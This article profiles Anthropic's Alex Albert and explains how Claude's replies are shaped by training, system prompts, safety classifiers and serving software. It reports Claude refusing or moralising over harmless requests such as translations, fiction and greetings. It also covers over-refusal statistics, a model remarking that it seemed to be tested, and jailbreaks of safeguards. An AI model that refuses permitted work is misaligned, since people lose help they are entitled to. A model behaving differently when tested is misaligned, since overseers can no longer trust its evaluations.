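# Alex Albert on Claude's behaviour, refusals and published system prompts

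## Who Alex Albert is and what determines Claude's replies

Alex Albert works at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, and became one of its main public voices on how Claude behaves. Outside the company, he is known largely for what he wrote in 2024. In March he described a recall test in which Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, remarked that someone seemed to be testing it. In August, when users complained that Claude had become less helpful, he replied that Anthropic had "made no changes to the 3.5 Sonnet model or inference pipeline", which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. That month he also announced a public log of the standing instructions that Anthropic gives Claude in its own apps. He has also spoken about Claude's character and its refusals of harmless requests.

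Albert grew up in central Washington and studied computer science at the University of Washington, according to a conference biography, AI Engineer's *Alex Albert*. While still a student he created Jailbreak Chat, an open collection of "jailbreaks", prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safeguards. He announced his move to Anthropic at the end of June 2023. In *Anthropic's first prompt engineer*, Albert (2023) called himself the company's "resident prompt engineer", though he later said in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Claude Interpreter* that his official title was "prompt engineer and librarian". Prompt engineering means wording instructions so that a model does what the user wants, and Anthropic's job advertisement, *Prompt Engineer & Librarian*, describes it as a hybrid of programming, instructing and teaching. Albert helped large customers with their prompts, fine-tuned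 and evaluated models, and worked on the launch of Claude 3. In spring 2024 he took over developer relations, the team that helps outside programmers build on Claude. By January 2025 his profile on the social network Bluesky listed him as Head of Claude Relations. According to Behind the Craft's *Inside How Anthropic Is Building the Next Claude* (2026), by May 2026 he was a research product manager on a team that decides, before training begins, what the next model should be good at.

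### Four things behind a reply

Albert's statements concern different parts of a system, and a claim about one part is easily mistaken for a claim about the whole. Four things determine the reply a person sees from Claude: the trained model, the system prompt, the safety classifiers and the inference pipeline. Suppose a woman with a sore back opens Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, and asks how much ibuprofen an adult can take in one day. Her question is harmless and the answer is on the packet, but it slightly resembles a question that someone planning an overdose might ask.

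The trained model is the very large set of numbers that training produces, and it turns the text of a conversation into a reply. Albert compared making it to moving a car down a factory floor. In pre-training, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts how it responds, and a final evaluation follows, with safety checks along the way. Claude learns most of what it knows about ibuprofen in pre-training, but its willingness to share that knowledge depends more on fine-tuning. The model can therefore give the woman the wrong dose, or it can refuse to answer because it has learned to avoid anything that resembles an overdose question. The second failure is an unnecessary refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

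In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it wants, says that the document directly shapes training, and warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. Explaining why a particular model turned out as it did is harder, even for staff. When his interviewer asked why Claude wrote so well, Albert gave some credit to deliberate work on its character and some to luck, saying "we put the model in the oven" and wait to see what comes out. If the company cannot easily explain the good prose, it probably cannot easily explain the model's caution about ibuprofen either.

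The system prompt is text that a product's operator places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Anthropic is the operator of Claude.ai and the Claude apps. Outside developers put Claude into their own products through an interface called the API, where Anthropic does not add its Claude.ai prompt and developers can write their own. One sentence in a system prompt can produce a habit that looks like a trait of the model, without any retraining. Albert gave an example in an April 2024 post that Willison reproduced. Claude had been responding as if it could open web links, so in mid-March Anthropic added a line instructing it to explain that it could not and to ask the user to paste in the text.

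The instructions relevant to the ibuprofen question are in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, under the entry for Claude Opus 4.7 dated April 16, 2026. Anthropic asks Claude to use accurate medical information where relevant, which favours a straight answer. But it also tells Claude to withhold information that could be used for self-harm, including information about medications, when the person asking has first mentioned emotional distress or a difficult experience, and to address the distress instead. If the woman had opened by saying that she'd had a horrible week and her back was killing her, this instruction, read strictly, would cover her, and the same model that would otherwise have given her the number may offer only sympathy. Some refusals of this kind will protect someone, but this one would not protect her, and a developer who sent the same message through the API, without Anthropic's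 prompt, might well get the answer.

Besides Claude.ai and the API, Anthropic sells Claude in products such as the programming tool Claude Code and the office assistant Cowork, each of which adds its own prompt and tools to the model. The same model can therefore respond differently depending on where it runs, which Behind the Craft lists among the lessons of its interview with Albert. A report that Claude refused a request is incomplete unless it identifies the product.

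A safety classifier is a model, separate from the one writing the answer, that screens requests or replies and can block or reroute them. Like any classifier, it will sometimes flag harmless messages and miss harmful ones. If it took the ibuprofen question for a sign of danger, the woman might get no reply, or a reply from a different model. A milder intervention is to add a reminder to the conversation. In the Opus 4.7 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude that it may receive "reminders" when a message triggers a classifier or meets some other condition, and names six, including a cyber warning and an ethics reminder. None of the six names refers to medicine or self-harm, so the ordinary dose question may well not trigger one. If it did, Claude would be responding to the reminder as well as to her question, and she could not tell whether a guarded answer came from training, the prompt or the reminder.

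The last part is the inference pipeline, the servers and software that run a finished model and return its replies. People tend to overlook it, but it can spoil an answer that the other parts got right. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three faults that Anthropic admitted to in September 2025: some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Stray characters could matter a good deal in an ibuprofen dose. InfoQ (2025), in its account of the same faults, noted that Claude runs on three different hardware platforms, so there are more places where such errors can go unnoticed. These faults are more likely to produce a garbled or mediocre answer than a polite refusal, so the other three parts are likelier causes of a refusal.

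A single product's software can cause similar problems. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained for weeks about worse results. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, relayed Anthropic's finding that the faults were in the program around the models, not the models themselves. Once a session had sat idle for over an hour, one fault kept discarding Claude's earlier reasoning, which made Claude seem forgetful.

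Albert's August 2024 assurance covered the model and the inference pipeline but did not mention the system prompt or the classifiers. It could therefore have been entirely true even if a user was right that Claude's answers had changed.

### What an outsider can inspect

The system prompt is the most open of the four, but it is only partly public. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, as of late November 2026, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including all those with web search turned on, use versions it does not publish. If the woman has web search on, which would be sensible for a question about medicine, the published text is only a guide to the prompt Claude receives.

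Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so outsiders cannot inspect them to explain a refusal, but anyone can test how the model behaves without permission. A tester could send the ibuprofen question through the API a hundred times, ask it a hundred times on Claude.ai, and compare the number of refusals. A large difference would suggest that the system prompt or something else specific to Claude.ai was responsible. A high count in both places would suggest that training was. The method is crude, since API requests also pass through servers and perhaps classifiers that the tester cannot see, but it is the best check available on a claim about refusals.

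It also assumes that the model behind the name stays the same. In June 2024 Willison noted that the API name of Claude 3 Haiku ended in a date, and that Anthropic said it would change the name after any update. That promise is useful because a silent change would break it, but users cannot verify that Anthropic is keeping it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) acknowledges that a person querying a model today cannot check that the reply came from the model the developer names, rather than from a cheaper substitute or through an attacker.

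The researchers behind that work have built a prototype remedy, FlashProve, which lets a provider commit cryptographically to a particular model and then attach to each reply a proof that this model produced it. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reported that it generated proofs for Meta's 400-billion-parameter model Llama 4 Maverick at 110 tokens (roughly, word fragments) a second on one high-end chip. The obstacle is the overhead, which Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, put at 70 to 95 times. Such a proof could establish which model answered the woman, but not why it turned her down.

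Outsiders rely almost entirely on Anthropic's word about its classifiers and inference pipeline. They can see the effects and sometimes get an explanation afterwards. Anthropic's explanations have been fairly detailed. The company told Fortune (2026) that it had fully documented the causes of the Claude Code problems, and it rejected the charge that it had not been open with users. Users cannot test some of its assurances, such as the one Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quoted from the September 2025 report, that the company never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

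A company can be sincere and still be wrong about its own servers. Users began reporting worse answers in August 2025. On September 12, Anthropic announced in its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the root causes. The Decoder reported that Anthropic admitted the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long, so an employee who said in mid-August that nothing was wrong might have believed it.

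### The record of Albert's statements

Albert posts mainly on X and sometimes on Reddit, and many of the posts are available largely because an article or blog quoted them. The record therefore reflects what other people chose to quote. Willison's weblog has eleven items from 2024 under Albert's name. Most concern new features for developers or advice on prompting, and only the line about web links and the August assurance directly address why Claude behaved as it did. Quotations also tend to leave out the complaint a post answered and the replies to it.

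Paraphrase adds another risk, because readers may attribute a reporter's inference to Albert. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior* reports Albert as saying that disclosure would become regular, and infers that the published prompts would probably change with each major update or new model. Albert's post, which the article reproduces, promises to log changes to the default prompts on Claude.ai and the mobile apps. The expectation about new models was a reasonable guess by the reporter, so nobody should hold Albert to it.

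Other channels fill few of the gaps. Albert's newsletter came out almost weekly in the spring of 2023, with issues on jailbreaks and on the safety of GPT-4, a model from Anthropic's rival OpenAI. After he announced the new job, there was one more issue, in May 2024, about companies that build products on top of language models. On Bluesky, between December 2024 and February 2025, Albert wrote mostly about product news such as phone widgets and fonts. The long interviews are better evidence because a transcript includes both the question and the answer. The published notes to the 2026 interview, however, are a summary by its host, Peter Yang, in his own words.

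For much of this period Albert's job was to promote Claude. He described his aim in developer relations as making it easier for people to "build on Claude and use Claude generally". He says on his X profile that the opinions there are personal. That is reasonable for casual remarks, but when he begins a sentence with "we've made no changes", he is plainly speaking for the company.

Albert promotes Claude, but he also admits its limits and his own. In July 2024 he conceded that getting Claude to see images better through prompting had been "a tough nut to crack", and he told The Cognitive Revolution that he was speaking out of his depth on alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as their makers intend. He was more careful about company business. When the host, Nathan Labenz, asked whether Anthropic deliberately avoided advancing the frontier of AI, Albert replied that the company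 had never said so and referred him to an essay on its website.

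## Refusals and character in the trained model

### How Anthropic counts refusals

In fine-tuning, Anthropic trains Claude both to help people and to avoid harm, and the two aims conflict. Rewarding a model for helping will sometimes lead it to help with something dangerous, while rewarding it for avoiding harm can teach it to refuse too often, since a refusal rarely does damage that a grader can see. The model also has to generalise from its training examples. If most examples that mention killing are sinister, the model may lecture a programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process.

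To count such failures, testers need prompts they know are harmless and a way to recognise refusals. The Claude 3 model card, *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), describes two public test sets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and chatbots, divided into a toxic part, where a good model should refuse often, and a non-toxic part, where it should rarely refuse. XSTest has about two hundred harmless prompts, many of which sound alarming. Anthropic detected refusals by having a second model grade the replies after seeing a few worked examples, and by using a program to search them for phrases typical of refusals. Both methods will catch a flat "I can't help with that" more reliably than an answer that leaves out the useful part.

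Anthropic's headline result in March 2024 was that Claude 2.1 had wrongly refused 35.1% of the XSTest prompts and Claude 3 Opus only 9%. Albert does not seem to have posted about these figures. In *On Claude 3.0* (2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted another Anthropic employee, Karina Nguyen, who admitted that Claude 2.1 "was over-refusing" and said that the refusal rate on harmless WildChat requests had halved. Mowshowitz called the old rate of about 25% "stupidly high". He had never seen a rate like that in practice and assumed that the test set was meant to probe the limits. WildChat does include ambiguous requests and political discussions, so it may well contain more awkward material than his daily use.

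The claim that Claude 3 refused less was also truer of some Claude 3 models than of others. Three months later, when Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it published the rates for the whole family in its *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum*:

| Model | Toxic WildChat requests refused | Harmless WildChat requests refused | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 90.0% | 6.6% | 33.1% |
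| Claude 3 Sonnet | 93.6% | 8.8% | 36.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.0% | 11.9% | 8.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.4% | 11.0% | 1.7% |

On XSTest, the two cheaper Claude 3 models did about as badly as Claude 2.1. Only Opus, which people had to pay for, had improved. On ordinary WildChat traffic, the order is nearly reversed, and Haiku, the smallest model, refused least. The most likely explanation is that the tests measure different skills. To do well on XSTest, a model must recognise that a request is harmless despite an alarming word, which takes some understanding. Haiku may do well on WildChat partly because it refuses less there in general, since it also refused the fewest toxic requests.

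Albert defended Claude 3.5 Sonnet in August 2024. One table includes two figures for how often the model refused harmless requests, 1.7% and 11%, so someone could use the table to argue either that the model hardly ever refused them or that it often did.

Anthropic also built internal tests from requests that had led to complaints from customers and users. One was a request for help with a science-fiction novel, which Claude 2.1 refused on ethical grounds. Claude 3 Opus helped outline the novel. These tests are useful for finding faults, but they favour the newer model. Anthropic chose the prompts because Claude 2.1 tended to fail them, so almost any successor would do better on them, even one with new faults on other kinds of request.

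In February 2025, Anthropic announced in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) that the new model made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor. That figure came from internal tests of the ordinary mode. With extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, the reduction was 31%. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rate. A 45% reduction would bring a rate of 11% down to about 6%, but a rate of 1.7% down to just under 1%. In an outside test on a narrower subject, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 198 of 200 questions about political speech, which is consistent with Anthropic's claim.

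### Fable 5 and its classifiers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In its *System Card* (2026), the company reported that the model very rarely refused harmless prompts in the areas it had tested, including users' wellbeing and political bias. The next day, in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (2026), Thomas Claburn of The Register reported that the product had refused a greeting and a request to edit a résumé. The two accounts are compatible because Anthropic was describing the trained model, while the refusals Claburn described came from the safety classifiers around it.

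Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted partners. Anthropic considered Fable 5 fit for general release because it added classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival). When one of these classifiers fires in the Claude apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Developers on the API did not get this automatic fallback by default. Another classifier, for work on frontier AI models, at first operated without notifying users. When Anthropic made it visible, the company warned Fortune that false positives might rise.

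Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes both justified and unjustified blocks, and the rate can vary widely between users. A biologist might be blocked in most sessions even if someone planning holidays never is. Tech Brew reported that Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor with early access, complained to readers that the guardrails tripped "way too often". Outside benchmarks also found higher rates on harder material. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but still had the highest score yet recorded.

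Better training does not loosen the filter in front of a model. The classifier can stop an exchange however the model would have judged the request, so a student's question may be blocked even if Fable 5 could tell it from a poisoner's. Improving the model can even make the filter stricter, because a single missed request could lead to more harm when the model is more capable, which strengthens the case for blocking anything doubtful.

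Wrongly blocked requests are a bigger problem when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in ten thousand is dangerous and a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in a hundred. Out of a million requests, it would flag nearly 10,000 harmless ones and at most 100 dangerous ones, so at least 99 in every 100 blocked requests would be harmless.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this zone a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It reasoned that a jailbreak often shifts the boundary only a little, so a user who gets past the classifier would reach harmless requests instead of dangerous ones. The precaution is sensible, but it mostly affects people with ordinary questions. After Amazon researchers found a way around the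 cyber safeguards, the US government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic withdrew the model for everyone. It restored the model on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but, as Anthropic acknowledged, flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

By contrast, Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026), it acknowledged that it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. A question about the safe daily dose of ibuprofen could easily have been blocked. Anthropic had since rewritten the classifier's rules to describe in detail the harmless uses it should allow, then retrained it. In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. It expected the biggest difference on everyday matters such as symptoms and lab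 results. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

Later releases have not removed the problem. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, Anthropic reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but said the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. On its product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, the November release, the company still warns that Opus models will answer many queries on biology and cybersecurity.

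Some refusals in 2026 came from the trained model rather than a classifier. In July a writer for Android Authority described in *I used to love Claude* (2026) how Claude refused outright to help with a story in which aliens deliver lost texts that cast doubt on religious claims, even after the writer explained that it was fiction. The writer then sent the same prompts to the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, in a new conversation and got the story. A model's output is partly random, so a borderline request can succeed on one try and fail on the next, and a single screenshot is little evidence of how often a model refuses. When the same writer asked Fable 5 about the biology of an imaginary alien, the app immediately switched to Opus 4.8, which indicates that a classifier was triggered.

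This writer also complained of preaching, which refusal counts can miss. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 recorded a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, the company's name for replies that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Such a reply can pass a refusal test because it may still answer the question. The programmer David Heinemeier Hansson described a plainer case in *I'm sorry, Dave* (2026). He asked Claude to translate a blog post into Italian, with no other instruction, and by his account it refused on ideological grounds.

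### The needle-in-a-haystack post

On March 4, 2024, the day Anthropic launched Claude 3, Albert posted what he called a "fun story" from internal testing. It concerned the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which testers hide one sentence in a long text and ask the model about it. Anthropic chose each hidden sentence from a set of 30 and placed it at different depths in texts of up to 200,000 tokens. The surrounding text was either a collection of essays by the investor Paul Graham or a mixture of Wikipedia articles and legal, financial and medical documents. Claude 3 Opus found the sentence 99.4% of the time on average and 98.3% of the time in the longest texts, compared with 92.7% for Claude 2.1 in the longest texts.

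In the example Albert posted, the hidden sentence was a claim that the most delicious pizza topping combination is figs, prosciutto and goat cheese, attributed to an "International Pizza Connoisseurs Association". The text around it was about programming languages, startups and finding work you love. Opus quoted the sentence correctly and added that it seemed out of place and might have been inserted "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Anthropic had supplied the reply's opening words, "Here is the most relevant sentence in the documents:", at the end of the prompt because they made the models less likely to refuse the task.

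Albert wrote that he had never seen a language model do this and praised its "meta-awareness". VentureBeat, which reproduced the post that day, reported that several engineers and users were awed by what looked like a new level of self-awareness. VentureBeat itself was more cautious, writing that Opus could have learned about this kind of test from its training data and matched the pattern, which would not show that it knew what it was or could think independently.

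That explanation is plausible, though a simpler one may be enough. Human writing is full of trick questions, planted errors and people remarking that something doesn't belong. A model that can find one sentence about pizza among essays on startups has already detected the mismatch, and guessing at a reason for it isn't much harder. It is unknown how often Opus made such guesses. Albert posted one output, and the model card has the same one, with the comment that such remarks appeared "in certain instances".

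Whatever was going on inside the model, tests should be realistic, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it does with customers. Albert called for the industry to replace artificial tests with realistic ones, and Anthropic conceded in the model card that the contrived nature of this test could become a limitation. A model might also recognise a refusal test, since a list of two hundred odd little questions does not look much like ordinary conversation.

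When Nathan Labenz raised the post in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution a couple of months later, Albert said he had not expected it to take off. He was more careful this time, saying that spotting a test does not mean a model is self-aware and that people should wait for more thorough evaluations. In recent system cards, Anthropic measures how often a model mentions that it is being tested and also looks for signs of this awareness in the model's internal activity, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

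### Character training and the question of experience

Albert told Labenz that his first long conversation with Opus gave him a feeling he found hard to quantify. The replies were less robotic than those of earlier models, he said, and seemed to pick up on the nuances between his words. Labenz was more struck by Claude's willingness to discuss its own "subjective experience". He had expected a company to take the easy option of forbidding the subject.

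Albert traced this behaviour largely to Anthropic's work on Claude's character, led by the researcher Amanda Askell. He said Anthropic was "just honest with Claude" about what the company knows and doesn't know. It did not try to make Claude believe false things or push it towards one answer on unsettled questions, and he thought Claude's readiness to speculate followed from that.

Labenz pressed Albert on what being honest with a model means in practice. Albert replied that it was part of Constitutional AI, in which Anthropic writes down principles and a model judges replies against them. Claude therefore learns how to discuss consciousness through training, rather than by being told the truth about it. If a principle says to treat Claude's consciousness as an open question, training strengthens replies that explore the question and weakens those that flatly claim or deny an inner life.

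In June 2024, Anthropic published the fuller account that Albert had promised, in an essay titled *Claude's Character*. Claude 3 was the first model to go through character training, which the essay describes as a variant of Constitutional AI. Researchers choose a trait, such as curiosity or open-mindedness, and Claude writes messages that a user might send on subjects where the trait matters, including questions about Claude itself. Claude then writes several replies to each message and ranks them by how well they fit the trait, and Anthropic trains on the rankings. Researchers check the results but do not grade individual replies. Anthropic also released a filmed conversation between Askell and a colleague. DARG's *Smash the vase* (2025), which transcribes the ending, classes the conversation as promotional, and the same caution applies to much of what Anthropic publishes about Claude's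 personality.

If training rewards Claude for expressing thoughtful uncertainty about its inner life, Claude will do so whether or not it experiences anything, so its answers can't show whether it does. Its denials would have been just as uninformative if Anthropic had trained it to deny experience. Later models raise this problem themselves. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic reported that the model often notes that it may describe its situation positively only because of its training.

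Character training may also explain less than Albert suggested. In a 2026 post on what it calls the persona selection model, Anthropic agreed that it trains Claude to be warm and have good character, but argued that AI training tends to produce human-like behaviour by default. It added that it would not know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like. On that view, a good deal of Claude's talk about itself comes from the human writing it learned from, and character training mainly steers that talk.

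In 2024 the written principles were a list, most of which Anthropic had published the year before. By February 2026, when Askell discussed them with Alan Rozenshtein and Kevin Frazier on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026), they had grown into a 20,000-word document. Anthropic now uses it both when training Claude on example replies and when rewarding the better of Claude's own replies.

Albert would not guess whether Claude has an inner life. Labenz raised the argument of people who want to "free Claude", that humans have a long record of denying the inner lives of others, and said he had himself been taught as a child that animals feel no pain. Albert asked in reply how he could know that Labenz had subjective experience. Asked for a probability, Albert said, "I can't give you that", and called the matter a fundamental question of life and philosophy. He did say that Anthropic was starting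 to look at whether models might deserve moral consideration.

Two years later, Anthropic had researchers working full time on what it would mean for Claude to be a conscious actor, according to Peter Yang of Behind the Craft in the notes to his May 2026 interview with Albert. In Yang's summary, the question has become more pressing because Claude does more work on its own. Anthropic still has no official position on it.

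## The published system prompts

Parts of Claude's system prompt were public before Anthropic began logging it. In March 2024, the month Claude 3 came out, Amanda Askell posted its short system prompt on Twitter and explained it piece by piece. Willison, in *The Claude 3 system prompt, explained*, was glad to see a company proudly documenting its prompt instead of hiding it. Albert's post about web links, which Willison (2024) reproduced on April 18, disclosed a line added in mid-March to stop Claude "thinking it can open URLs".

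### How one line corrected Claude

The fault probably came from training. In the text a model learns from, people who receive a link usually go on to discuss the page, so a model may do the same even when it can't open the link. Anthropic could have trained the model further on examples of the right reply, but that is slower and can disturb other behaviour. Instead, it added one sentence to the system prompt telling Claude to admit that it couldn't open links and to ask for the content.

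From then on, when a user of the apps pasted a link, the model processed the sentence together with the message, which made the admission more likely. The model's weights had not changed, so a developer who sent the same link through the API without a similar instruction could still have received a confident summary of a page Claude had never seen.

Fixes like this go out of date. By April 2026 Claude had tools for searching the web and fetching pages, and Anthropic was guarding against the opposite mistake. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) notes that Anthropic tells Claude in the Opus 4.7 prompt to look for a suitable tool before claiming to lack access to something.

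### The August 2024 release

Users learned about the link line a month late, from one employee's post. Anthropic had no regular place to announce such changes. It started release notes for its API and apps in June 2024, but Willison (2024) wrote in *Anthropic release notes* that he really wanted notes on the models themselves.

On August 26, Albert announced on X that the release notes had a new section for system prompts. It contained one prompt each for Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all dated July 12. He promised that Anthropic would log changes to the default prompts on Claude.ai and in the mobile apps, and added that the system prompt does not affect the API.

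SiliconANGLE pointed out that the post gave no reason for the decision. Albert gave one in an accompanying Reddit message, quoted by Willison (2024), where he wrote that users had said they would appreciate "more transparency as to when changes, if any, are made". In the same message, he responded to complaints that Claude had become less helpful. The log was little use for settling those complaints because it began with a single version of each prompt, with no earlier text to compare. It has nothing from the first weeks of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June, and it also lacks the March prompt that Askell annotated.

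The Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompt was the longest of the three. It instructs Claude to respond "as if it is completely face blind". Claude must never identify a person from a face in an image or imply that it recognises them. It may discuss a person the user names, but without confirming that the image shows them. The words "as if" indicate a rule rather than an inability, and Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, wondered whether the models might be better with faces through the API than he had assumed. Without the published prompt, a user of the app would probably have taken the behaviour for an inability.

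Anthropic had also rewritten its instructions on controversial topics. Under the March wording, Claude was to help people express widely held views "even if it personally disagrees", then add a discussion of broader perspectives. On controversial subjects it was to give "objective information" without implying that both sides were reasonable. Under the July wording for 3.5 Sonnet, Claude helps regardless of its own views and gives clear information, without announcing that the topic is sensitive or claiming to present objective facts. The newer version leaves less room for lecturing. It also fits the argument in *Claude's Character* that a model with biases shouldn't pose as an impartial one. But Claude 3 Opus kept the older wording on widely held views, so a user who switched models in the app to get a better answer was also switching instructions, and could easily have attributed the whole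 difference to the model.

In the third instruction, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid filler such as "Of course!" and "Great!", and never to open with "Certainly" in any way. Willison enjoyed lines like this because they reveal the annoying habits that Anthropic was trying to correct. The text he quoted is about filler and applies to all messages, although SiliconANGLE read the ban as advice against sounding too definite on controversial subjects.

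### How people received it

Willison welcomed the release and compared the prompts to documentation the companies had never thought to write. The Decoder's *Anthropic reveals some of Claude's secret sauce* noted that AI companies usually treat system prompts as trade secrets and that OpenAI had not disclosed its own.

Slashdot's *Anthropic Publishes the 'System Prompts' That Make Claude Tick* excerpts a TechCrunch report by Kyle Wiggers, who described the changelogs as the first of their kind from a major AI vendor and thought they would put pressure on competitors. He also concluded that, without human guidance, the models are "frighteningly blank slates". That goes too far, because a blank slate would not need an instruction to stop beginning its replies with "Certainly". *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) later reported that Claude Opus 4, queried through the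 API without Anthropic's prompt, still introduced itself as Claude and described itself as helpful, harmless and honest.

Some of the experts in ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* saw a commercial motive for publishing the prompts. Alastair Paterson, who runs the data protection firm Harmonic Security, thought Anthropic wanted to look more open than OpenAI and Google, and had probably judged the publicity worth any added risk. He may well be right, but that doesn't make the prompts less useful to readers.

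Attackers might study the published prompts for weaknesses. Vincenzo Ciancaglini of the security company Trend Micro accepted that this could help with some jailbreaks, but said that many others don't depend on the system prompt and often begin by trying to make the model forget it. Shaked Reiner of CyberArk Labs argued that attackers would get the prompts anyway, so publication mainly helped ordinary users. Peter van der Putten, of Pegasystems and Leiden University, called the release significant for AI ethics but warned against overestimating either the danger or the importance of the prompt. Later events supported his warning about the prompt's importance, because two years later the most conspicuous refusals of harmless requests came from Fable 5's classifiers, which the published prompts do not control.

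One Slashdot reader objected that nobody should enforce restrictions through a prompt, because a model may ignore or misread it. That is a fair point about security, but much of Claude's prompt concerns tone and formatting, where an occasional lapse does little harm.

### What changed after 2024

Anthropic kept the promise to maintain a log. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the archive had grown from one page into an index with a page for each model. It includes revisions made between model releases, such as the January 18, 2026 update to Haiku 4.5's original prompt of October 15, 2025. These revisions are the most useful entries for a user who suspects that Claude has changed while its name has stayed the same.

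Willison also maintains a public collection that checks for new versions daily and shows the differences between versions word by word. He has an OpenAI model summarise the changes because he doesn't trust Claude to summarise instructions that may be influencing it. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) is dated November 9, so the archive was still growing that autumn.

Comparing versions shows that many instructions are temporary. Drew Breunig, who writes about building software with language models, had called some lines in the Claude 3.7 prompt "hot-fixes", short patches for bad behaviour until training could correct it. They included instructions to number the letters when counting them in a word and to quote every premise of a classic puzzle before solving it. All of them were gone when Claude 4 arrived in May 2025. Breunig asked how many Rs are in "strawberry", saw that Claude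 now answered correctly, and inferred that training had almost certainly replaced the fixes.

Willison's tests support only part of that inference. Claude Sonnet 4 counted the Rs correctly, with and without Anthropic's prompt. But when he gave it an altered riddle in which a surgeon, plainly described as the boy's father, says he can't operate on his son, Claude answered that the boy must have two fathers. Restoring the old puzzle instruction didn't help. Anthropic may therefore have removed that instruction because it didn't work, so its removal is poor evidence that the fault was fixed.

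Anthropic sometimes restores instructions it has removed. The Opus 4.6 prompt of February 2026 included an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Anthropic dropped it for Opus 4.7, and Willison presumed that the new model no longer had the habit of using them. In September, Anthropic restored the instruction in the prompt for Fable 5.1 and added that such words sound disingenuous. Breunig (2026) guessed in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* that Anthropic had either found the habit hard to train out or noticed it too late.

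The log records what Anthropic changed but not why. In the same Fable 5.1 revision, Anthropic deleted a passage on over-reliance that had instructed Claude not to encourage people to keep talking to it or thank them merely for reaching out. Breunig suggested an innocent reason, that the passage had made conversations end abruptly, and a worse one, that it had reduced use of the product. Anthropic kept a narrower rule that Claude should not press someone to stay once they are ready to leave.

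### Instructions about refusing

Several revisions address unnecessary refusals. In the Claude 4 prompt, Anthropic told Claude to assume an ambiguous request is legitimate if it could be. It also told Claude not to say why it was refusing or what the request could lead to, since this "comes across as preachy and annoying". Anthropic went further in the November 2026 prompt for Opus 5, telling Claude to decline only when helping would create a concrete, specific risk of serious harm. Under that prompt, a request that is merely edgy or uncomfortable doesn't qualify.

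Anthropic is stricter elsewhere in the Opus 5 prompt about children's doses of over-the-counter medicines such as ibuprofen. If a parent asks for one, Claude must find the product's label and report what it says. Without web search, it must not give a dose from memory and should refer the parent to the label, a pharmacist or a doctor. This refusal is easier to defend than most, because the right dose depends on the child's weight and the particular product, and the parent probably has the bottle at hand.

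The rules on copyright in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) are much broader. Claude may not reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books, even in part, unless it knows that a song or poem first appeared before 1929. After declining a request, it must also decline reworded versions for the rest of the conversation. The ban also covers lines that a person pastes in one at a time and describes as their own song. This will stop some people from extracting a famous lyric by pretending to have written it, but Claude could also refuse a songwriter who is working on a new chorus.

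Anthropic also forbids Claude from drawing known characters. In the prompt's example, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude offers a skateboarding axolotl instead of Sonic. Willison typed in the parent's request, and Claude offered the axolotl in almost the same words as the example. This is unusually direct evidence that the published text was in use and determined the reply.

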